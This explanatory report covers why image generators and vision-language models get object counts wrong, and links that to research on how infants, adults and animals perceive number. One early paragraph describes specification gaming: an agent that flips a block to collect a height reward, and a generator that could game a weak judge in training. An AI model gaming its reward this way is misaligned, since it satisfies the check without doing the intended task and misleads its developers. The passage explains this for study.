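# What numerosity research reveals about specification failures in generative models

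## What happens when a model is asked for seven apples?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Suppose a user types "seven red apples on a wooden table" and gets an attractive picture that matches the description except that it shows five apples. Researchers call the number of items in a set its numerosity, meaning the quantity that a viewer perceives or a picture shows, as distinct from the word or digit that names it. The picture in this example has a numerosity of five, although the user asked for seven.

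A specification failure is an output that breaks a requirement stated explicitly in the prompt. Number is a convenient requirement to study because people can mostly agree on whether a picture contains seven apples, while whether it is "moody" enough is a matter of taste. Psychologists have also spent decades dividing the human ability to perceive number into recognising up to about four items at a glance (subitizing), estimating larger sets (the approximate number system) and keeping track of individual items (object files), which gives researchers distinctions to test in generative models.

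Some disappointing pictures are not specification failures. A prompt for "some apples" leaves the number open, so five apples satisfy it as well as seven would. Specification failures can be harder to identify in practice because some systems rewrite the prompt before generating the image. Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent image generator with a "prompt enhancer", a language model that expands a short request into a detailed one. If such a module turned "a few apples" into "seven apples" and the picture showed five, the generator would have failed to follow the prompt it received, but the picture would still satisfy the user's request. If the enhancer dropped the word "seven" from a request, the user could get the wrong number of apples even though the generator had followed its prompt.

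A person or program has to count the apples, and may or may not include one that is half hidden behind another or reflected in a polished bowl. Researchers who need thousands of counts often use an object detector, a program that marks each object it finds in a picture. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, warn that detectors miss objects in dense crowds, and the people they hired to count sometimes disagreed. A correct score can also mislead. In an example from *FineGRAIN* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, a low score for "six oval stones" may mean that the number is wrong or that the stones are not oval, so a judge has to score each requirement separately.

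Specification gaming is a different problem. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the term for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving its purpose. In one of their examples, designers wanted an artificial agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives two conditions for specification gaming: the model's developers or users did not intend the action, and the action scores highly on the evaluation. Producing five apples when asked for seven meets the first condition but not the second, at least if the evaluation checks the number of apples.

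Developers often train a generator further with an automatic judge that rewards pictures for matching their prompts, as the Qwen Team did. If such a judge could not distinguish five apples from seven, a five-apple picture would score well in training even though the prompt asked for seven. Gaming the judge in training would then cause a specification failure in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "specification failure" differently, to mean a defect in the stated objective itself. In the apple case, the objective is stated correctly but the output doesn't meet it.

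### From prompt to picture

Many current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a plain account of how they learn to do this. During training, a program takes a picture with its caption and mixes the picture with random noise:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture is almost clean when a is near 1 and almost pure noise when a is near 0. A neural network, the denoiser, receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the noise that was added. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between its prediction and the true noise. That formula has no term for the number of objects, so the word "seven" in a caption matters only so far as it helps the network predict the noise. Most of what the network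 has to predict about a picture of seven apples, such as where the red is and how the light falls, has little to do with there being exactly seven.

Generation begins with the text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into vectors, or lists of numbers. Older systems use encoders such as CLIP, which was trained to match captions to pictures, and several recent ones use a full language model. The program then generates random noise as a starting state. The denoiser uses the prompt's vectors to estimate the noise in the current state, and the program removes part of it. This repeats, typically for a few dozen steps, and the denoiser receives the prompt's vectors again at each step.

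Most systems also exaggerate the influence of the prompt. At each step the denoiser makes one guess with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program combines them:

final guess = guess without prompt + s × (guess with prompt − guess without prompt)

Setting s above 1 moves the picture further toward the prompt, but makes the results somewhat less varied. To reduce computation, the process usually runs on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate network expands into pixels at the end. Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 16.

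Some sampling procedures add no randomness after the starting noise. If their settings are also fixed, the prompt and the starting noise together determine the picture, a property that Yue and Vance use. A researcher can therefore keep the noise, change "seven" to "five", and attribute any difference between the two pictures to the changed word.

### From picture to words

A vision-language model (VLM) works in the other direction, taking a picture and a question and answering in text. Given a photograph of seven apples and asked how many there are, it should write "seven". In *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book on VLMs, Vo (2026) reduces almost all of these models to encoding, reasoning and decoding.

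The vision encoder cuts the picture into small square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each into a vector. It then combines information across the vectors, so that the vector for a patch of red apple skin also reflects what surrounds it. A connector converts these vectors into a form the language model can process. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that uses a small network to compress each two-by-two block of visual features into one "visual token". A token is the unit a language model processes, usually a word or part of one. The language decoder processes the visual tokens along with the question and writes its answer one token at a time, each time computing the probability of every possible next token.

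The grid of visual tokens divides an image without regard to where the apples are. If each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, an image 1,024 pixels on a side becomes 1,024 tokens. An apple in the foreground covers dozens of them, while two small apples at the back of the table may share one. To get to the word "seven", the model has to turn these patches into a quantity and the quantity into a word.

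### Where "seven" can drop out

An image generator's text encoder can lose the number. It may turn "seven apples" and "eight apples" into nearly the same vectors, or encode both as something like "a fair number of apples". The denoiser receives only these vectors, so no later step could restore the difference.

The requested number can also be lost in the layout. An ordinary diffusion model has no separate planner, so "planning the layout" is shorthand for what the early steps settle. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes generation as refining coarse structure into fine detail, and *Same Seed, Different Picture?* (Duan, Feng et al., 2026) traces a picture's composition to the coarse part of the starting noise and the very first steps. If those steps leave five round red patches on the table, the remaining steps may well turn them into five well-rendered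 apples. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the number of objects is always settled along with the composition.

Keeping the objects apart is a separate difficulty. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) models the requested objects as competitors for a limited number of distinguishable regions in the picture. In the simplest version of this idea, each of n apples lands at random in one of M places, and any two that land in the same place merge. While the picture is fairly empty, the average number of apples lost is close to n(n − 1)/2M. With 50 places (an arbitrary figure), a request for seven apples loses about 0.4 of an apple on average and a request for fourteen loses about 1.8, so doubling the request more than quadruples the loss. A generator could encode "seven" perfectly and still lose apples this way, unless something coordinates where they go.

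Finally, a person filling a bowl can count the apples, find five and add two, but the basic diffusion procedure stops after its last step without checking the number. The denoiser receives the prompt at every step, but its task is to predict noise, and no step compares the number of apples drawn with the number requested. An automatic judge used in training does make some such comparison, but only on training pictures, so it doesn't check the one the user receives. A developer can add an outside check, such as having a VLM count the apples and generating a new picture if the count is wrong, but this works only if the VLM can count.

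*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides the task similarly for VLMs. The model has to tell the objects apart, register how many there are, and attach the right number word to that quantity. A wrong answer can come from any of these stages, and the answer alone doesn't show which one failed.

### Where the process breaks, and why

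A model asked for seven apples may draw five because of a missing representation, meaning that none of its internal states carries the needed quantity. It may instead have a readout failure, in which the quantity is present inside the model but does not determine the output. A VLM that represents seven apples internally but writes "six" has a readout failure. So does a generator whose text encoder clearly separates "seven" from nearby numbers but whose denoiser does not use the difference.

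A generator asked for seven apples has two numbers to deal with, the number requested and the number of apples formed so far, and it might represent one without the other. Similarly, a VLM might mark each apple separately at some layer without having any state that varies with the total. An outside observer could add up the marks and get seven even if the model never does.

The third explanation is a training gap, a failure that the same architecture would not show if it were trained on different data or with a different objective. A training gap can underlie either of the other two failures, because it explains why the process breaks, while they identify where. If captions in the training data rarely gave exact numbers, a text encoder might never learn to separate "seven" from "eight", and the result would be a missing representation. If the encoder had learned the difference from ordinary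 text, but the denoiser was trained on too few pictures with stated counts to connect it with anything visible, the result would be a readout failure. The alternative to a training gap is a limit in the architecture, which no change of data or objective would remove.

Developers already sort failures by cause when they choose a repair. When its image generator produces bad outputs, the Qwen Team adds training data if examples were scarce, adjusts the rewards if reinforcement learning fell short, and improves the prompt enhancer if the model has the ability but the wording of the prompt did not bring it out. The first two causes are training gaps as this report uses the term. The third is closer to a readout failure, and improving the enhancer does not explain why the original wording failed.

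To find where a model loses information about number, researchers need to examine its activations, the values its layers compute while processing an input. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, on those activations to test what information they contain. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the simple example of a translation model. If a probe can learn to tell from one layer's activations whether the input was English or French, that layer carries the information. For number, researchers would train a probe on activations from many prompts or pictures, then test whether it identifies the right quantity for new ones.

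In an intervention, a researcher changes a model's activations and records what happens to the output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains one common form using two sentences for a language model to complete, one about the city of the Eiffel Tower and one about the city of the Colosseum. The researcher copies an activation from the first run into the second. If the answer shifts from Rome to Paris, that activation was enough to cause the change. For apples, the researcher would copy the activations at the number word from a run with "three apples" into a run with "seven apples", with the same starting noise, and count the apples that appear.

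A successful probe shows that information is available in a model's state, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that this is not evidence that the model uses it. A failed probe doesn't establish that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe, the simplest and most common kind, can miss information that a more flexible probe would recover. A missing representation is therefore harder to establish than a readout failure, because one well-tested probe is enough to find a quantity, while many must fail before its absence is believable.

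Neither tool reveals much about training. Testing directly for a training gap requires retraining the same architecture on different data. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, using artificial data sets in which they control how often each concept appears and which combinations are left out. This is practical for small models, but retraining a large commercial generator is expensive, and outsiders usually cannot do it because they have neither the data nor the means.

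## How do people and animals perceive number without counting?

Someone who glances at three apples on a table knows at once that there are three. With thirteen apples, the same person has to count them, which takes a few seconds, or guess, which usually gives a number near thirteen. Infants and many animals have no number words to count with, yet they also treat small and large sets differently. Psychologists largely agree on how speed and accuracy change with the number of items, but they have argued for decades over whether those changes come from two mental systems or one.

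### Small sets at a glance

E. L. Kaufman and three colleagues coined the term "subitizing" in 1949, from the Latin *subitus*, meaning "sudden". In the standard experiment, viewers see dots on a screen and say how many there are as fast as they can. Trick and Pylyshyn (1994), in *Why are small and large numbers enumerated differently?*, put the extra time per item at 40 to 100 milliseconds for sets of fewer than four and at 250 to 350 milliseconds for sets of more than four.

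George Mandler and Billie Jo Shebo proposed in 1982 that viewers recognise small numbers by their shape. One dot is a point, two make a line and three usually make a triangle, but larger sets have no characteristic shape unless someone arranges them in a familiar pattern, such as the six on a die. The proposal explains why people read dice so quickly. It explains less well why people can tell two, three and four dots in a straight row apart at a glance, since all of them make a line.

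Trick and Pylyshyn instead attributed the limit to an early stage of vision. On their theory, the visual system attaches a kind of pointer to several items at once, before the viewer attends to any of them, and it has only about four pointers. A viewer can name a small number quickly because every item already has its pointer. When there are more items than pointers, attention has to move around the display, which produces the steeper rise in response time.

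### Estimating larger sets

To study the approximate number system (ANS) in adults, researchers have to stop them from counting. In *Nonverbal Counting in Humans*, Whalen, Gallistel and Gelman (1999) adapted a task from animal research. They asked adults to press a key a given number of times, so fast that they could hardly count even silently. The adults also estimated the number of flashes in a rapid, irregular sequence. In both tasks, the average response grew in proportion to the target number, and so did the spread of responses. Someone whose key presses typically varied by 2 when the target was 10 would vary by about 4 when it was 20.

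A simple model describes this pattern. Each time a person sees n items, the ANS produces an estimate drawn from a bell curve with

mean = n and standard deviation = w × n

The constant w is the Weber fraction, and a smaller w means more precise estimates. An estimate rounds to the right number if it falls within half a unit of n. The chance of that is 2Φ(0.5/(w × n)) − 1, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. Setting w at 0.15, a reasonable value for an adult, gives these results:

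| Items shown | Standard deviation | Chance that the estimate rounds to the right number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 73% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 7 | 1.05 | 37% |
| 20 | 3.00 | 13% |

The model works well for twenty items but badly for four. People name four dots almost perfectly, but the model predicts that they will be wrong four times in ten. For the model to predict 99% accuracy at four, w would have to be just under 0.05, about a third of the value that fits larger sets. This discrepancy is an important argument for a separate small-number system.

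The same model covers comparisons between two sets. Most people can tell that a quickly flashed picture of 50 apples shows more than one of 30, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The difference between estimates of a items and b items has a standard deviation of w × √(a² + b²), so a person with a w of 0.15 should choose the 50 apples about 99% of the time. In the model, accuracy depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, a pattern known as Weber's law, so the figure is the same for 5 apples against 3. For 50 apples against 45, the figure drops to 69%.

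Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, looked for a ratio limit on the ability to tell numbers apart in infants too young to have words for number. They showed each of 16 infants a series of displays, all with 8 dots or all with 16, until the infant lost interest. Then they alternated between the two numbers. The infants looked at the new number for 6.2 seconds on average and at the old one for 4.7, and 12 of the 16 looked longer at the new one. When a second group of 16 infants saw 8 and 12 dots, they looked about equally long at both.

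The 6-month-olds could therefore distinguish numbers in a ratio of 2 to 1, but apparently not 3 to 2. Yet earlier experiments had found that infants can tell two items from three, which is also a ratio of 3 to 2. If Weber's law governed both cases, 2 against 3 would be just as hard as 8 against 12. Xu and Spelke speculated that infants keep track of the individuals in a small set, and perceive the number of a set as a whole only when there are too many individuals to track.

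Researchers have also found this kind of blur in single brain cells. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) describes number-tuned neurons in people, monkeys and birds that each fire most for one preferred number of dots. A neuron that prefers four also fires for three and five, but less strongly. Neurons with higher preferred numbers respond to a wider range of numbers, as expected if the spread grows with n.

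Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018), in *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, found that dots and written numerals engage different groups of neurons. Neurons tuned to dots responded most to one number and gradually less to numbers further from it. Those tuned to numerals responded categorically, so a neuron that responded most to 4 responded no more to 5 than to 9. The brain apparently handles perceiving a quantity and reading its symbol separately, even in adults who have connected the two since childhood.

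### Keeping track of individual objects

People can follow several things without registering how many there are. In 1992, Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs demonstrated one way they do this. A letter appeared briefly in each of two boxes, the boxes moved, and then a single letter appeared in one of them. Participants named it faster if it had appeared earlier in the same box rather than the other one. They seemed to keep a temporary record of what they had seen in each box, and the record moved with the box. Psychologists call this record an object file, and people can hold about three or four at once.

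Object files contain no symbol for a total. Three open files represent the number three only in that there is one file per object, and a further step would have to turn that into a quantity. In *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More*, Feigenson, Carey and Hauser (2002) described how to tell from behaviour whether infants rely on object files or on estimates. Infants' success should depend on the ratio between the sets if they estimate, but on whether each set is small enough to track if they use object files.

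An experimenter put crackers one at a time into two opaque containers while an infant of 10 or 12 months watched, and the infant then crawled to one container. Each infant made only one choice, so none could learn from practice. With 1 cracker against 2, 13 of 16 infants in each age group chose the larger number, and the result for 2 against 3 was the same. With 2 against 4, only 8 of 16 did, and with 3 against 6, only 6 of 16, both consistent with random choice. Two against four has the same ratio as one against two, so estimation alone doesn't explain why the infants succeeded at one and failed at the other.

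In earlier work by Hauser and Carey, rhesus monkeys choosing between boxes of apple slices showed a similar limit. They chose the box with more slices when comparing 3 with 4 but failed when comparing 3 with 8, even though the difference was larger. The limit applied to each box separately, since the monkeys succeeded with 3 and 4 despite seeing seven slices in total.

Feigenson and colleagues also tested some more mundane explanations. Infants who could see the crackers on open trays preferred six to three, so they had not been satisfied with just three. Infants also tended to choose two crackers over one when the experimenter lowered each cracker into the container, took it out and put it in again, which made the event as long as the one with two against four. This result was weaker, with 12 of 16 infants choosing two.

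Each comparison tested 16 infants, so the failures are less certain than the successes. If 8 of 16 infants choose the larger set, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The case for object files therefore depends more on the whole pattern of results, including those from monkeys, than on any single comparison.

The size of the crackers mattered too. Given a choice between one huge cracker and two small ones that together had half its area, 12 of 16 infants took the huge one. When the total areas were equal, they had no clear preference. The infants apparently kept a file for each cracker but compared the total amount of food. Passing a test with small numbers therefore does not prove that an infant has compared numbers.

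Object files also work only for things that hold together. Xu and Spelke describe experiments in which infants kept track of solid objects shaped and coloured like piles of sand as an experimenter added one to another, but failed with the same amounts of real sand in piles.

### One system or two?

Small sets might seem special only because neighbouring small numbers differ by larger ratios. Four is a third more than three, whereas nine is only an eighth more than eight. Revkin, Piazza and colleagues (2008), in *Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?*, tested this using larger numbers with the same ratios. In one task, 18 adults named sets of 1 to 8 dots. In another, they saw sets of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 dots, and answered in tens. The ratio between 30 and 40 is the same as between 3 and 4, so both tasks should be equally hard if people use a single estimation system that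 follows Weber's law.

The experimenters hid the dots behind a flickering pattern and required an answer within a second, which left no time to count. They also trained the participants and corrected their mistakes, because people have much more practice at naming 3 than 30. Participants still made almost no errors with 1 to 4 dots, but their errors rose steeply from 5. In a second task, which used multiples of ten from 10 to 80, they were often wrong at 20 and 30. Overall, they were wrong on 21% of trials with 1 to 8 dots and 51% of trials with 10 to 80.

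Revkin and colleagues also compared individuals, estimating each person's Weber fraction from a separate task in which participants chose the larger of two sets of dots. The average Weber fraction was 0.18. People with smaller Weber fractions did better on large sets but not on sets of 1 to 4, and the Weber fraction had almost no correlation with the largest number a person could subitize (−0.03). This near-zero correlation is weak evidence on its own, because with only 17 people in the analysis, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.46.

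The naming results are hard to reconcile with the model in which spread is always w × n. They do not show that there are two systems, because a single system need not follow that model. Cheyette and Piantadosi (2020), in *A unified account of numerosity perception*, derived a different one by asking what an observer with limited capacity ought to do. Their ideal observer chooses its estimates to

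minimise the average of (estimate − n)², with information used ≤ the smaller of B and R × t

Here t is the viewing time, R is the rate at which the observer takes in information, and B is the most information the observer can use, however long they look. Information is measured in bits, and one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. The model also assumes that people need small numbers far more often than large ones, so small numbers take fewer bits to represent. Its formula gives about 2.7 bits for recording a two exactly, 3.9 for a three, 4.7 for a four and 7.4 for a ten.

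Cheyette and Piantadosi inferred an average capacity of 4.2 bits for their participants, enough to represent three exactly and four almost exactly. Beyond that, an observer has to approximate, and the errors grow roughly in proportion to the number. The same rule produces both the sharp break near four and the proportional growth in errors. Estimated capacity ranged across participants from 2.8 bits, enough to subitize two items, to 5.7 bits, enough for five and nearly six.

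Cheyette and Piantadosi tested the model in four online experiments, each with 100 participants who saw flashes of 1 to 15 dots. People made errors even on small sets when a flash lasted only 40 milliseconds, and these errors disappeared with longer flashes. A fixed limit of four pointers does not by itself explain why the range people judge accurately shrinks with less viewing time. The model also fitted the answers better than the w × n model, even when they let the w × n model's precision improve with viewing time.

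A sudden change in behaviour is a poor guide to whether there are two mechanisms. A horse shifts abruptly from a walk to a trot as it speeds up, but it uses the same four legs for both.

Brain recordings have not settled whether people perceive small and large numbers with one system or two. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2023) recorded from single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe while people judged whether a number of dots was odd or even. The task requires an exact number, because an estimate that is off by one gives the wrong answer. As Medical Xpress (2023) reported, participants made practically no mistakes up to four dots, but above four they made more errors and took longer to think. The neurons' tuning changed at about the same point and was sharper for numbers up to four than for larger ones. This fits two systems well, but a single system that runs short of capacity near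 four should also represent small numbers more sharply.

In *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* (2021), a similar network of cortical regions responded when people in a scanner viewed 1 to 7 items and when they viewed 1 to 64. This is only modest evidence that the two ranges share a mechanism, because neurons in the same region can work in different ways.

Experiments suggest that people need attention to judge small sets accurately, but results conflict for larger sets. Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008), in *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation*, gave people a second task to do while they judged number. Accuracy on small sets fell severely as the second task became more demanding, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that pointers attach before attention is involved. Judgements of larger sets also suffered, and Vetter and colleagues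 inferred that a single mechanism, which needs attention, handles both. Burr, Turi and Anobile (2010), in *Subitizing but not estimation of numerosity requires attentional resources*, found that only small sets depended on attention. Their results suggest that estimation could operate at every number, with attention, when available, making judgements of small sets more precise.

Some tasks show no break at four. In *Variability signatures*, Cordes, Gelman and colleagues (2001) showed adults a numeral and had them tap that many times, too fast to count. The spread in the number of taps, relative to the target number, was the same for small and large numbers. According to *Distinct Cerebral Pathways for Object Identity and Number in Human Infants*, monkeys trained over many trials also lacked the limit that untrained monkeys had shown with the apple slices. The ANS can evidently handle small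 numbers, whether or not a more exact process usually takes over.

Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi (2024), in *Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics*, traced the limit to memory for where things are. They asked 100 people both to estimate numbers of dots and to notice which location in a display had changed. The information capacities they inferred from the two tasks correlated at 0.65. They also fitted their model to the cracker experiment and found its predictions compatible with the infants' choices, given the uncertainty that comes with such small samples.

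Cheyette and colleagues now propose that a system for picking out individual objects supplies the input to a system that computes their number, rather than arguing for one system over two. *On the functional independence of numerical acuity and visual working memory* (2024) defends the opposing view that precision with number and short-term visual memory are separate, while acknowledging that the two rely on overlapping brain regions. The evidence rules out the plain w × n model as a full account of how people name the size of small sets, but it does not yet show whether the extra precision comes from a dedicated mechanism or from a shared capacity that small sets do not use up.

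### Number, or area and density?

Both sides of that debate assume that people perceive number, an assumption Tali Leibovich and colleagues challenged in 2017. More apples usually cover more of the table, have more visible edge and lie closer together, so a person could pick the larger set by judging any of these. Leibovich and colleagues argued that experiments had not established an inborn sense of number, and that children may learn to separate number from other magnitudes.

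Careful design cannot remove the problem entirely, for reasons of simple arithmetic:

total area = number × average area of an item
number = density × area of the region the items occupy

If an experimenter doubles the number of dots and keeps their size the same, their total area doubles. Shrinking the dots to keep the total area constant makes their average size a cue instead. Doubling the number must also change either the density of the dots or the size of the region they are spread over.

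An experimenter can change which cue varies with number, as Xu and Spelke did between the two stages of their experiment. In the first stage, displays of 8 and 16 dots had the same total area on average but different densities. In the second, the displays had the same density, midway between the earlier two, but different total areas. An infant judging by density would have found both test displays equally unfamiliar. An infant judging by total area would have reacted the same way whichever number it had seen first. But infants used to 8 dots and infants used to 16 both tended to look longer at the number that was new to them.

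A more elaborate version of the objection is that people combine several cues, but not every combination would undermine the case for number. A viewer who multiplied density by the area of the region would get the number of items, and it would be odd to say that this viewer was not perceiving number. The objection requires a combination that gives the wrong number for some displays that people judge correctly.

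The size and spacing of dots can bias people's judgements of how many there are. Sam Clarke and Jacob Beck argued in 2021 that this bias does not show that people fail to perceive number. Similarly, in the Stroop effect, people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue because the word interferes with their answer, even though they see the blue.

Clarke and Beck also stress that number, unlike area, depends on what counts as one item. When experimenters join pairs of dots with thin lines, viewers report fewer items, though the lines hardly change the area or density of the ink. Estimates of flashes and key presses also weaken the objection, because those events have no surface area, though experimenters still need to control for their duration and rhythm.

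The objection is strongest for crowded displays. In *Distinct Neural Signatures for Very Small and Very Large Numerosities*, Fornaciai and Park (2017) describe how the smallest difference people can detect stops growing in proportion to the number of items, and grows with its square root instead, once the items are dense enough to form a cluttered mass. People viewing such displays may be judging texture. For separate, visible items, there is good evidence that people perceive number and that area and density influence the result.

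### What the errors would look like

These findings suggest that the first pattern to look for in any counter's errors is a sharp limit near four, where the counter is almost always right up to three or four items and becomes unreliable soon after. A decline in accuracy as the number grows is not enough to show such a limit, since accuracy in the w × n model with w = 0.15 already falls from 90% at two items to 60% at four without any break. Feigenson and Carey (2003) add a comparison that separates object files from estimation, because with object files success stops at a set size of about three, however favourable the ratio. A sharp limit would not show whether the counter has a special small-number mechanism or a general capacity that runs out.

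The ANS can be identified by answers whose spread grows in proportion to the number being estimated. Detecting this pattern requires repeated answers to the same number, because a single accuracy score does not measure how widely the wrong answers scatter. Researchers divide the standard deviation of the answers to each number by their average. In estimation, this ratio stays roughly constant as the number grows.

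The spread of answers grows more slowly with number in step-by-step counting than in estimation. Cordes and colleagues explain that a counter who occasionally skips an item or counts one twice has a small chance of error at each step, and these errors partly cancel. The spread therefore grows with the square root of the number. Going from 10 items to 40 doubles the spread in counting but quadruples it in estimation. Judging dense texture can also produce a square-root pattern, so this test for counting works best when the items are well apart.

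The third pattern is that errors don't depend on the type of object. A counter that represents number itself should make similar errors with apples, dots and chairs. One that relies on area will misjudge sets of large items, and one that relies on familiar shapes will do better with the dots on a die than with the same dots scattered. Object files work for any type of object that holds together, but not for substances like sand, as the infants' trouble with it shows. A fair test needs objects that are equally easy to tell apart from their neighbours, because even a counter with a general sense of number could do worse with grapes in a bunch than with apples on a table.

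## Why can a child see three objects and still hand over the wrong number?

Most children learning English can recite the numbers from one to ten early in their third year, and they have been able to tell two things from three since infancy. Yet they may grab a handful of apples when a parent asks for three, because a child can have both skills without knowing which quantity the word "three" stands for. Children usually need a year or more to learn the meanings of all the number words they can recite. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether children in this period don't understand counting or understand it but have trouble showing it.

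### Turning a word into a set

The standard test is the give-N task, in which an experimenter asks a child to hand over a stated number of objects. Sarnecka and Carey (2008), in *How Counting Represents Number*, used a dinosaur puppet, a plate and 15 plastic lemons. The experimenter first asked, "Can you give one lemon to the dinosaur?" Once the child had put something on the plate, the experimenter asked, "Is that one?" and let a child who said no try again. The experimenter next asked for three lemons, then raised the number by one after each success and lowered it by one after each failure, up to a maximum of six. The task ended once the child had succeeded at least twice at one number and failed at least twice at the next.

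The scoring has to allow for luck, because a child who always gives two lemons will be right whenever asked for two. Sarnecka and Carey therefore counted it as a failure at "two" if a child gave two lemons when asked for another number. They credited a child with a number only if successes outnumbered failures by at least two to one. They also alternated requests for five and six, because for many of the children a handful of lemons happened to be five.

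*Can Generative Multimodal Models Count to Ten?* (Rane, Ku and colleagues, 2024) likens asking a child to hand over a certain number of objects to giving an image generator the prompt "five lemons". In both cases, the child or program is given a number word and has to produce a matching set. Asking a child how many lemons are on a plate is more like asking a model to count the objects in a picture, since the set already exists and the child or model only has to supply the word.

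### From "one" to any number

Karen Wynn used the give-N task in two studies, published in 1990 and 1992. *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* (Le Corre, Van de Walle and colleagues, 2006) summarises her findings. Children learn the meanings of the number words one at a time and in order. A "one-knower" gives one object when asked for one. When asked for any other number, the child gives more than one, but the amount is unrelated to the request. The child next becomes a two-knower and then a three-knower, with about four or five months between levels.

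After "three" or "four", children seem to learn the rest of their counting words all at once, and they begin to count objects out when someone asks for a large number. Wynn found no children who knew "four" without also knowing the other words they could count with, though later studies found a few. Children who have learned all their counting words are called cardinal-principle knowers, or CP-knowers, because they understand that the last word of a count gives the size of the set. Children at earlier levels are called subset-knowers, because they know the meanings of only some of the words they can recite.

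English-speaking children typically become one-knowers between two and a half and three, and in Wynn's data they became CP-knowers at about three and a half. Some children are CP-knowers at an age when others know only "one". Learning may also take longer than Wynn's data suggest. FORRT's *Children's acquisition of the number words and the counting system*, an entry in a database of replication attempts, lists a 2021 study in which it took far longer than Wynn had assumed. The order of the levels is better established, and researchers have found it in children learning Japanese, Mandarin and Russian as well as English.

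When an experimenter asks a two-knower for five lemons, the child grabs some and hands them over, and would do much the same if asked for three or six. The child probably won't count them. Only 6 of the 37 subset-knowers in Sarnecka and Carey's study ever counted aloud during the task, compared with 24 of the 36 CP-knowers. Yet all but two of the 73 children could recite the number words up to ten, and most could point along a row of ten objects, saying one word for each.

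Even prompting a subset-knower to count often doesn't help. Le Corre and colleagues asked children to count what they had given and make sure it was right. If the count came out wrong, the experimenter said the puppet had wanted a different number and asked the child to fix it. Of the 19 subset-knowers who had given the wrong number and then counted it correctly, 11 never fixed a set in the right direction. Most often they left the set unchanged and said it was right, but some added toys when there were already too many. Of the 10 CP-knowers in the same position, 7 always fixed the set correctly. Wynn had also seen children change the count instead of the set, for example by counting three objects as "one, two, five".

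Counting a set means pairing each item with the next number word, then taking the last word as the total. Subset-knowers can often do the pairing, but they don't use the last word to decide whether they have given the right number.

### Do they not understand, or can they not show it?

In 1978, Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel set out five principles that anyone who counts correctly has to respect:

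- **One-to-one:** each item gets one number word, and only one.
- **Stable order:** the words come in the same order every time.
- **Cardinal:** the last word gives the number of items in the whole set.
- **Abstraction:** any collection of things can be counted, whatever the things are.
- **Order irrelevance:** the items can be counted in any order, and the total is the same.

Gelman and Gallistel argued that children understand these principles before they can count well, and that this understanding guides them as they learn the number words. Some young children use their own list, such as "one, three, four, six", but always recite it in the same order. A few count with the alphabet. Gelman and Gallistel compared these mistakes to a child saying "goed" instead of "went", which is wrong but shows the child is applying a rule.

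On this view, give-N underestimates what children know. To hand over five lemons by counting, a child has to realise that counting would help, remember "five" while saying the other number words, and stop at the right moment. If the set is wrong, the child also has to work out whether to add or remove lemons. A child could understand counting and still fail at any of these steps.

A child who has just counted a set aloud may take the question "how many?" to mean that the count was wrong. Gelman once asked undergraduates how many blocks were in a set of 18. All of them counted, but only one repeated the last number as the answer. Undergraduates understand counting, so a child who doesn't repeat the last number may understand it too.

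If subset-knowers understand counting but find give-N too demanding, they should do much better on an easier task. Le Corre and colleagues tested this by giving the same children give-N and an easier task, in which the experimenter asked a puppet to put six, seven or eight toy elephants into a can. The puppet counted aloud as it dropped them in, but it stopped at five when asked for six and went on to nine when asked for eight. The experimenter then asked the child, for example, "Is that six?" The child didn't have to count, remember a target for long or build a set.

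CP-knowers answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 53% for one- and two-knowers and 52% for three- and four-knowers. Guessing would give 50%. Six of the 24 subset-knowers answered all of the first three questions correctly. A child who guesses yes or no has a one in eight chance of doing that, so about three of the 24 would be expected to do it by luck.

In another easy task, the experimenter showed children cards with stickers and asked, "What's on this card?" Le Corre and colleagues looked at the cases in which a child counted four or more stickers correctly and then gave a number. That number matched the last word of the count 99% of the time for CP-knowers and 6% of the time for two-knowers, although the two-knower figure comes from only four children. A third of the three- and four-knowers did well enough on the cards to count as CP-knowers, so give-N seems to underrate some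 of the more advanced children.

Sarnecka and Carey found that asking "how many?" can also make children look more knowledgeable than they are. An experimenter counted the vegetables in a picture that the child couldn't see and then asked how many there were. Subset-knowers gave the last word of the count 68% of the time. Many of them had apparently learned to answer this way without knowing that the word describes the set, so they could correctly answer "five" and still be unable to hand over five lemons.

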